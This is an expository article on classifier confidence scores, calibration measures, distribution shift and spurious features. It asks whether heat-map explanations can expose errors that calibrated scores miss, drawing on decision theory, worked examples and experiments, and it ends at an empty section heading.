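# Overconfidence under distribution shift: when explanations can reveal errors that confidence scores miss

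## Confidence, calibration, distribution shift and explanations

A classifier is a computer model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or patient records, into a fixed set of classes. With each answer it usually outputs a confidence score, which is the probability it assigns to that answer. People use the score to decide which answers to accept and which to check, but it can be badly wrong on inputs that differ from the training examples. Researchers have therefore asked whether explanations of individual predictions could help people catch errors that the score does not reveal.

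Several image classifiers label photographs of a bee on a bird feeder "hummingbird", even though no bird is visible and "bee" is one of the available classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) collected such images and traced the mistake to ImageNet, the labelled photographs used to train the classifiers. About 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs show a feeder, another 15% show part of one, and hummingbird feeders appear in no other class. The classifiers came to treat a feeder as evidence of a hummingbird, and could assign that class high confidence when the bird was missing. The collection is weak evidence of how common the error is, because it was built by searching for pictures that fooled the models. Could an explanation, such as a heat map highlighting the feeder, have warned the user when the confidence score did not?

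Anyone can see that a bee is not a hummingbird, but a doctor reading a scan cannot easily check a model's answer. Whether explanations can reveal errors that confidence scores miss matters more in cases like the scan. A serious objection is that an explanation might add nothing if the confidence score were accurate.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Most neural-network classifiers compute one number for each class, the logit, and turn the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

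$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \cdots + e^{z_K}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence score. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the confidence score is 84%. The probabilities across the model's classes add up to 100%, whatever the input.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

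$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. Of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the classifier is overconfident.

The probability in this definition is taken over a distribution of inputs and labels, so a classifier can be calibrated on one population of cases and miscalibrated on another. Calibration also does not apply to individual predictions. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single answer is either right or wrong, so its confidence can match the outcome only at 0% or 100%. Lane also distinguishes calibration of the top class, which is the usual meaning and the one used above, from stricter versions that cover the probabilities of all the classes.

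Overconfidence can arise without any change in the data. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in them. Guo and colleagues connect this to the overconfidence of the deep networks they studied. However, Lane notes that some more recent designs are among the best calibrated.

The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

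$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in group $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The result depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups, and it can be unstable on small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

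Averaging within a group also hides errors that cancel. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to each of 200 photographs, and gets 95 of the first 100 right but only 65 of the second 100. Overall it is right 80% of the time and the ECE is zero, but its confidence is too high for the second half. The two halves might differ in something an explanation could show, such as whether the model relied on the animal or the background.

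### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score separates right predictions from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, an analyst accepts every prediction above some confidence threshold, records what fraction of the right answers and what fraction of the wrong answers get through, and repeats this for all thresholds. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the equivalent formula

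$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(C^+ = C^-),$$

where $C^+$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and $C^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened:

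$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

In this two-outcome form, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of an event, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. With more classes, the score sums the squared differences over all of them, and some researchers then divide by the number of classes. A lower score is better, and computing it doesn't require choosing bins.

The table applies these measures to four invented scores. Each covers 100 predictions, of which 70 are right. For the Brier score, the "event" is a correct prediction.

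| Confidence assigned | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to every prediction | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 99% to the right ones, 90% to the wrong ones | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 90% to 50 predictions (45 right), 50% to the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 95% to every prediction | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

If a model is right 70% of the time, a constant confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. A score that gives 99% to correct predictions and 90% to errors is badly overconfident, but a user who rejected everything below 95% would catch every mistake. The constant still gets the better Brier score. The Brier score also doesn't show whether poor calibration or poor separation of errors is at fault. For this reason, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls it unsuitable as a pure measure of either property.

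Brier scores are also difficult to compare between datasets. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would score 0.25 on average if every event had a 50% chance, but 0.09 if every event had a 10% chance. A worse Brier score on new data may therefore just mean that the outcomes there are harder to predict. The score can also rank forecasts counterintuitively. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score (0.10) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125), even though the 0% forecast treats the event as impossible.

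### Temperature scaling

Recalibration means adjusting confidence scores after training so that they match accuracy. A very popular method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one positive constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$\pi_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \cdots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits of 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and confidence drops from 84% to 63%. Temperatures below 1 raise confidence. To choose $T$, an engineer finds the value that minimises the average of $-\log \pi_y(T)$ over labelled examples held out from training, where $y$ is the true class. This loss penalises the model for assigning the true class a low probability.

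Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive constant. This keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property. They also point out that if the model gets every held-out example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every confidence score goes to 100%. On a small held-out set, that could make overconfidence worse.

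In a two-class problem, temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence, so discrimination does not change. With more classes, some predictions can change rank because the new score depends on how the remaining probability was spread over the other classes. The method still adds no information about the input. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states more generally that methods that adjust a single score and keep its order cannot add discrimination that the model lacks.

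The method also assumes that the held-out examples resemble the inputs the classifier will meet later. When they do not, the correction can fail, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The joint distribution of the input $X$ and the label $Y$ can be factored in two ways, $P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$, and the common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

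Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Blurring a photograph of a dog makes the input unusual, but the right label is still "dog". A model that had learned $P(Y \mid X)$ exactly for every possible input would stay calibrated. Real models learn an approximation from their training examples, and it may not be accurate for inputs unlike those examples.

Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, the frequency of the classes, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For instance, a disease might be rarer at a new hospital. Suppose a calibrated model was trained on data in which half the patients were ill, and it gives a new patient an 80% probability of illness, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of patients at the new hospital are ill, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, and the correct odds for this patient are 4 to 9, or about 31%.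 The uncorrected model still outputs 80%, but someone who knew the new frequency could correct it with this calculation.

The relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, can also change. In a recession, loan applicants with the same income and debts as before may default more often, and a lender cannot tell how much more often from old data alone.

Finally, an input may belong to none of the model's classes. When a handwritten-digit classifier receives a letter, it still spreads 100% of its probability over the ten digits. It has no "none of these" option, so any label it gives is wrong.

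Real shifts often combine these kinds. For example, Roschewitz and colleagues list a chest X-ray task in which the scanner, the patient population and the frequency of disease all change. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution, whether or not its correct label is one of the model's classes.

### Spurious features

The bird feeder is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it, so the link can break elsewhere. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but a model could use it to predict age if the two were correlated in the training set. They add that deciding whether a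 feature is spurious requires knowledge of the subject, since statistics alone cannot show whether a connection is meaningful.

Some reliance on context is harmless. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it is enough by itself to make a model predict the class when the object is absent. Ordinary testing can miss this problem because test images usually come from the same source as the training images, and a feeder in those images usually appears with a hummingbird.

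Under covariate shift, the part of the picture the model relies on can stop going with the label as often as it did in training, even though a person would still label the whole picture the same way. For example, a person would label a bee on a feeder as a bee both before and after the shift.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a skin-cancer classifier that gave harmless moles higher melanoma scores when they had surgical ink beside them. Heat maps linked the false alarms to the ink, which may have been common in the melanoma training images.

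### Explanations and faithfulness

Those heat maps are feature attributions. A feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, by its contribution to the prediction. There are three main ways to compute one.

Gradient methods calculate how fast the model's output for a class $c$ changes with each part of the input $x_i$, $\partial f_c(x) / \partial x_i$. This is quick to compute, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes. A probability already close to 100% barely responds to tiny changes, so its gradient can be near zero even for a very important feature.

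Perturbation methods change or remove part of the input and run the model again. If the probability of the predicted class is $p(x)$ for the full input and $p(x \setminus i)$ without part $i$, the importance of that part is $p(x) - p(x \setminus i)$.

Removing one part of an image at a time can mislead when two parts each support the same prediction on their own. Suppose a photograph shows a hummingbird at a feeder, and a classifier gives "hummingbird" 90% with both visible, 60% with only the bird, 70% with only the feeder and 10% with neither. Removing the feeder lowers the score by 30 points and removing the bird lowers it by 20, but removing both lowers it by 80, so the separate removals leave 30 points unexplained.

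Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members, solve this by averaging over all the orders in which the parts could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of them without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. In the photograph, the feeder adds 60 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 45. The bird adds 50 or 20 points, so its value is 35. The two values add up to the full 80 points.

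The number of groups doubles with each extra feature, so software usually estimates the values or exploits the structure of the model. Someone also has to decide how to represent an absent feature, because filling the gap with grey pixels can give different results from filling it with pieces of other photographs.

Other explanations use training cases or concepts rather than scoring parts of the input. Nearest-example explanations show the training cases most similar to the new one, with similarity often measured in the model's internal representation. Related methods rank training cases by their influence on the prediction. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on an idea the user defined in advance, such as "stripes".

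Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, which is different from how convincing it looks. If the classifier relied on the feeder, a heat map centred on the bird would be reassuring but wrong. A faithful map would highlight the feeder, but the user would still have to recognise that a feeder doesn't prove the bird is a hummingbird.

Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful by deleting words or pixels, starting with those it ranks as most important, and measuring how quickly the model's probability falls. A steep fall suggests that the model relied on those features. But a sentence missing half its words, or a photograph with patches greyed out, is unlike the training data, so some of the fall may come from this shift in the input rather than from the loss of those particular features.

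## When a confidence score is enough and when an explanation can add to it

Software calculates a heat map from the input and the model's prediction, so the map cannot add any information about the case beyond what those two contain. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) used this fact to prove that such explanations are worthless to an ideal decision-maker. A revised version of the paper (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) also reanalyses two experiments on people. The proof is sound, but it assumes a great deal about what the decision-maker sees and knows.

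### Why an ideal user gains nothing

Hullman and colleagues treat the use of a model as a decision problem. The user chooses an action $a$, such as accepting a prediction or sending the case for review, without knowing the true state $s$, such as the correct label. A payoff $u(a, s)$ measures how well the action turns out. Before choosing, the user sees a signal $V$, which can include the input, the prediction and an explanation.

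The ideal user knows the joint distribution of signals and states, meaning how often each combination occurs. On seeing a signal $v$, this user works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The average result is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V = v\big]\Big],$$

and nobody who sees only the same signal can do better on average. Let $X$ be the input, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Z$ the explanation, where $Z$ is a function of $X$ and $\hat{Y}$. The proposition is

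$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

The proof uses the fact that $x$ and $\hat{y}$ together determine $z$, so $p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y})$. Adding the explanation therefore changes neither the probabilities nor the best action. Hullman and colleagues derive the result from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. Under this theorem, if someone can produce one signal from another without looking at the state, the new signal cannot be worth more than the original in any decision problem. Anyone with the input and the prediction can produce the explanation, and anyone with all three can discard it, so the input and prediction are worth the same with or without the explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had already made this point in passing, while calculating the best performance that a person and a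 model could reach together.

The proposition also applies to confidence scores, because a confidence score is a function of the input and so is worthless to the ideal user by the same argument. Hullman and colleagues note that even the prediction adds nothing for someone who has the input and knows the joint distribution. The ideal user would not need a classifier to recognise a bee on a bird feeder. We would need further assumptions to conclude that a real person who sees the score gains nothing from an explanation.

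### How real users differ

Some users see only the label and the score. A hospital might give a doctor a list of patients with the model's diagnosis and confidence for each, before the doctor opens any scans. The proposition does not apply to this doctor, because two scans with 90% confidence can have very different heat maps, so nobody can work out the explanation from the score alone.

Other users have the input but cannot extract everything it contains. Hullman and colleagues describe a "misinformed" user, who in effect reads a blurred version of the input, and a "misoptimizing" user, who knows the right probabilities but does not reliably pick the best action. A heat map could help the misinformed user if it is easier to interpret than the raw input, and it could help the misoptimizing user judge whether the prediction is right. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman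 describes how an explanation might do this by letting people compare their own idea of which features matter with the model's.

Judging a heat map requires some knowledge of how the features relate to the labels. A person without that knowledge could benefit only from an explanation that directly gave the probability that the prediction is correct, which would be a confidence score.

Extra information can also make people's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that this can happen when people treat an informative signal from a model as independent of what they already know. For example, a radiologist who has noticed a shadow on a scan might count it as evidence again when a heat map highlights it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) adds that when users try to infer why an algorithm highlighted certain features,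 the best highlighting rule becomes more complex and may confuse naive users.

The remaining assumption is that the ideal user knows the joint distribution where the model is used. This assumption fails under distribution shift, because a real user knows at best how the model performed on older data. An explanation cannot supply the new distribution, but it can show which features the model relied on, and the user can combine that with outside knowledge about which of those features are likely to stop predicting the label. For example, a classifier might correctly label a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder. The photograph and the label do not show whether the model used the bird or the feeder. If it used the feeder, it may also label a bee at the feeder as a hummingbird.

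### Calibration and sufficiency

For a user who sees only the label and the score, the explanation adds nothing if the score is sufficient. This means that, once the score is known, the explanation does not change the probability that the prediction is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid S = s, Z = z) = P(\text{right} \mid S = s) \quad \text{for all } s, z.$$

Here $S$ is the confidence score. If this condition holds and the user knows how often predictions with each score are right, the explanation cannot improve any decision about whether to accept a prediction. If the condition fails, the explanation would help for some payoffs.

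Calibration and sufficiency are separate conditions, and neither guarantees the other. A score of 90% is miscalibrated but sufficient if every prediction that receives it has a 64% chance of being right. In the earlier example of 200 photographs, the 80% score is calibrated but insufficient if an explanation could distinguish the more reliable half from the other.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measure how much reliability varies among predictions with the same score, and call the result the grouping loss. If $q(x)$ is the true probability that the prediction for input $x$ is right, the grouping loss at score $s$ is the variance

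$$\text{GL}(s) = \text{Var}\big[q(X) \mid S = s\big].$$

Recalibration cannot remove this variance, because it gives the same new score to every prediction that had the same old score.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for grouping loss in 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 30,000 pictures of ImageNet objects in other forms, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. They grouped each network's predictions by confidence, used half of the data to split each group by the network's internal representation of the images, and measured accuracy in each part on the other half. For most networks, accuracy differed substantially between parts of the same confidence group, even after recalibration. One recalibrated network was right about as often as its scores implied overall, but it was strongly overconfident on some kinds of picture and underconfident on others. The researchers found little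 or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

A confidence score may therefore be nearly sufficient on familiar data but not after a shift. However, the method only gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, so it could have missed some on the familiar photographs. The splits also came from the network's internal representation rather than from explanations. They seemed to follow how realistic a picture was, which a person could see without a heat map.

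A user who has evidence the model lacks can also need more than a calibrated score. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, for many payoff functions, there are data distributions on which a rational user can never make optimal decisions from calibrated confidence scores. It proposes a score calibrated separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people played an online card game with a model's help, and adjusting the scores in this way improved their results. A better score, rather than an explanation, can therefore supply some of what a calibrated score leaves out.

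### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs of animals at a new site, all with 90% confidence. In 600 cases it relies on the animal, and 90% of these predictions are right. In the other 400 it relies on the background, and only 25% are right. Accepting a prediction scores +1 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, while sending the photograph to a human reviewer scores 0.

If a prediction has probability $p$ of being right, following it yields $p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds. The table shows the results for users who have different information and follow every prediction they have no reason to doubt.

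| Information | Predictions followed | Right | Wrong | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score of 90% | 1,000 | 640 | 360 | −80 |
| Score corrected to 64% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation that identifies every background case | 600 | 540 | 60 | 420 |
| Explanation that flags 60% of background cases and 20% of sound ones | 640 | 472 | 168 | 136 |
| Explanation that flags 40% of both | 600 | 384 | 216 | −48 |

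Based on the original score, following the model looks clearly worthwhile, but the user who follows it loses 80. Methods that correct scores could lower the confidence to the true average of 64%. That is below two thirds, so the user would send everything to review and avoid the loss, but would also give up the 600 predictions that were worth following. Lowering the score cannot separate the good predictions from the bad ones, because all 1,000 photographs still have the same score.

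The perfect explanation and the useless one both lead the user to follow 600 predictions, but one yields 420 and the other −48. The difference depends entirely on which predictions the explanation flags. On average, a sound prediction is worth 0.7 and a background prediction −1.25. If the explanation flags a share $f_s$ of the sound cases and $f_b$ of the background cases, the payoff is

$$420(1 - f_s) - 500(1 - f_b).$$

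An explanation that flags 20% of the sound cases must flag more than about 33% of the background cases to beat reviewing every case.

The useless explanation still raises the payoff from −80 with the original score to −48. An experiment that compared only these two conditions would show a benefit, even though the flags were unrelated to whether the predictions were right. The user lost less because they made fewer bad bets. The corrected score yields 0, so comparing the explanation with it shows that the explanation does worse than correcting the score.

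Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that no rule based on the score alone can beat a recalibrated score with the right threshold. They divide the shortfall from an ideal decision into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping loss. If all the predictions within each of the two groups here are equally reliable, miscalibration accounts for 80 and grouping loss for 420. They also derive lower and upper limits on the part due to grouping loss from the payoffs, the recalibrated score and the grouping loss itself. With a grouping loss of about 0.10, the limits for these 1,000 predictions are about 253 and 439. An engineer could use such limits to estimate the possible gain before designing any explanation.

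The division depends on the payoffs. If a wrong answer cost 1 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%, and the user would follow every prediction whether they saw the original or the corrected score. Correcting the score would therefore gain nothing, while the perfect explanation would raise the payoff from 280 to 480. If a wrong answer cost only 0.2, even the background predictions would be worth following, so the explanation would change no decisions.

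In an experiment with six language models and 14 hate-speech datasets, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that calibration error was a poor guide to how much recalibration improved decisions. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than a simple one, but decisions improved more with methods that retrained part of the model or learned from the inputs as well as the scores.

If an engineer has labelled photographs from the new site, the score itself can reflect the lower reliability of background-based predictions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose a method that divides the inputs into regions and replaces each score with the accuracy of predictions that had the same score in the same region. The engineer could use a similar method to output 90% for animal-based predictions and 25% for background-based ones, and the user would then not need the explanation. Without labels, the engineer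 can't measure those accuracies. A user who knows that backgrounds are a poor guide to species can still become suspicious when an explanation shows that a prediction relied on the background, but would have to guess whether the accuracy was below two thirds.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. For instance, if a model answers that a maze has a way through and draws the path, the user can check the answer by tracing the path. Of the 29 experimental results they list, only five involved explanations that allowed this kind of checking. In those five, the person and the model together did better than either alone. Three other experiments had the same outcome, but the explanations may not have been the cause.

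In the worked example, a heat map centred on the background is valuable because the user only has to decide whether a prediction is reliable enough to follow. The heat map does not verify the prediction, since it does not identify the animal and one in four of the background predictions is right. Hullman and colleagues similarly reply to Fok and Weld that learning that a model is unreliable can help people make better use of their own knowledge. However, the listed experiments give reason to doubt that people often get this benefit from heat maps in practice.

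### Random heat maps and better decisions

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people recruited online to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 87% for the model. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when people saw the model's label, and to 72.5% when they also saw a heat map of the ten words with the largest weights. People who saw the label with randomly chosen words highlighted also followed the model more often than people who saw only the label.

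In their reanalysis, Hullman and colleagues estimate that the real heat map improved accuracy by 10 percentage points over the label alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13. The random heat map improved it by 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 10. Most of the benefit may therefore have been unrelated to which words the heat map highlighted.

The likely reason is that the model was much better at the task than people were, so anything that made them follow it more often would help. With the real heat map, people followed the model on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who followed an 87% accurate model on that share of reviews, randomly chosen, would be right about 71% of the time, close to the 72.5% that Lai and Tan observed. If a shift made the model less accurate than its users, the same increase in deference would make their decisions less accurate.

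The content of the real heat map may still have contributed something. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw the real heat map than when they saw the random one, and Hullman and colleagues estimate that the real one contained information that people's unaided judgements lacked. But Lai and Tan did not show a confidence score for each prediction, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the heat map would have added anything to such a score.

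Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether adding explanations to confidence scores made people more accurate. They chose book and beer reviews that the model classified as positive or negative with 84% accuracy, roughly the same as people working alone, and showed the comparison group the model's answer and recalibrated confidence. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when the words that most supported the answer were also highlighted. The highlights made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, though, people did somewhat better with the highlights when the model was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easier to spot.

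Hullman and colleagues estimate that the various explanations in these two tasks changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. They also calculated how much an ideal user who already knew people's unaided decisions could gain from the explanations, and the gain was close to zero in nearly every case. People probably overlooked little useful information in the explanations, because there was little there that people had not already used. The calculation groups similar texts, so its results depend partly on how the researchers formed the groups. Both experiments used test reviews from the same collections as the training data, so they don't show what effect the explanations would have under distribution shift.

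More fluent explanations do not necessarily improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by large language models led people to rely on a model's predictions more often, but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw the persuasive versions were also less likely to outperform the model than people who saw the prediction alone.

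## Corrupted photographs: calibrated classifiers that become overconfident

Ovadia and colleagues studied confidence scores under distribution shift, which the review experiments did not cover. They trained classifiers on ordinary data, recalibrated some of them, and measured their accuracy and calibration on increasingly distorted data.

### Sixteen kinds of corruption

The researchers first tested classifiers on handwritten digits, rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts. The main tests used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, producing 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The correct label for each photograph stayed the same, so this was covariate shift. They used only uncorrupted images for recalibration.

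Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the corruption grew stronger. The table gives the quartiles of the ECE over all the corrupted versions. Dropout here means averaging many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. The ensembles averaged the predictions of ten networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
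|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the uncorrected network's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 29 percentage points or more on average. Temperature scaling reduced that figure to 18 points. It worked well under mild corruption, but its ECE rose significantly as corruption increased.

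Temperature scaling could also make calibration worse. In a test on a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, the researchers replaced a growing share of the categories in the data with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

### Why one temperature is not enough

The best temperature depends on how far confidence exceeds accuracy, which can change with the data. Suppose a two-class model's logits typically differ by 4 on familiar photographs, which gives a confidence of 98%. If the model is right 90% of the time, a temperature of about 1.8 lowers its confidence to match.

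Now suppose that on blurred photographs the difference shrinks to 3 and accuracy drops to 65%. The raw confidence is 95%, and the old temperature lowers it to 84%, which is still 19 points too high. The right temperature would be about 4.8, but an engineer would need labelled blurred photographs to find it. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) propose that the engineer corrupt photographs on purpose and fit temperatures to those.

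### Why ensembles held up better

The networks in an ensemble learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ more on strange ones. The ensemble averages their probabilities, so disagreement lowers its confidence. For example, if five networks all give "cat" 95%, the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is 95%. If three give "cat" 95% but the other two predict "dog" and give "cat" only 2%, it falls to 58%.

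Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, and adding more, up to 50, still helped a little. They also tested single networks with twice as many filters, the units that detect patterns in an image. These larger networks were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage probably did not come from size alone.

An ensemble helps less when its networks share a mistake. If all five had learned to associate bird feeders with the label "hummingbird", each could be 95% confident that a bee on a feeder was a hummingbird, and their average confidence would also be 95%. The corruption tests provide little evidence about this case, because blur or noise degrades the whole picture rather than breaking the link between a background and a label.

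### Images from no known class

Some of the tests included inputs for which every available label was wrong. With most methods, the digit classifiers gave high-confidence answers to images of letters from the Not-MNIST dataset. The researchers also tested classifiers of bacterial DNA on a mixture of ten known classes and 60 unknown ones. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. That percentage depends on how many unknown bacteria are in the mixture, since every prediction about them counts as wrong.

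Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, report average confidence for similar tests. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 99% on digits and 82% on handwritten letters. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 80% on photographs of house numbers.

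The scores were lower on the house numbers than on the CIFAR-10 photographs, so they were of some use in telling the two apart. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

### How confidence can grow far from the training data

The training loss partly explains this overconfidence, because it keeps falling as confidence in the right answers rises. With two classes, the usual loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the right class's logit minus the other class's. The loss is 0.127 when $d = 2$ and 0.018 when $d = 4$, and it never reaches zero.

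Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked an image classifier as it went through the CIFAR-10 training data 200 times. Calibration was best after about 60 passes. After that, accuracy improved only slightly, while the network's confidence on examples it had been unsure about rose almost to the level of its confidence on the other examples.

The network's design also matters. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

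Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying almost any input $x$ by a large enough number $\alpha$ brings the confidence of such a network as close to 100% as one likes:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \pi_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

The proof follows the input outwards along a straight line. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, so the softmax gives that class a probability that approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have linear functions with the same weights in that region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

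For a one-dimensional example, take a classifier that distinguishes a small species of fish from a large one by length $x$, after training on fish between 10 and 30 cm long. Suppose its logits are

$$z_{\text{large}} = \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{x - 20}{2}\right), \qquad z_{\text{small}} = \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{20 - x}{2}\right).$$

The classifier labels a 24 cm fish "large" with 88% confidence and a 30 cm fish "large" with 99.3% confidence. A 60 cm fish is twice as long as any in the training data and may well belong to neither species, but the classifier labels it "large" with more than 99.9999% confidence. Doubling the temperature would only lower this to 99.995%, and a longer fish would bring the confidence back up.

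The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they scaled up random noise images until their CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of about 8. After they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

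This mechanism better explains overconfidence on noise and other extreme inputs than on blurred photographs, which may not be far from the training data in this sense. A calibrated classifier becomes overconfident on blurred photographs if blur reduces its accuracy more than its confidence.

### Overconfidence and loss of discrimination

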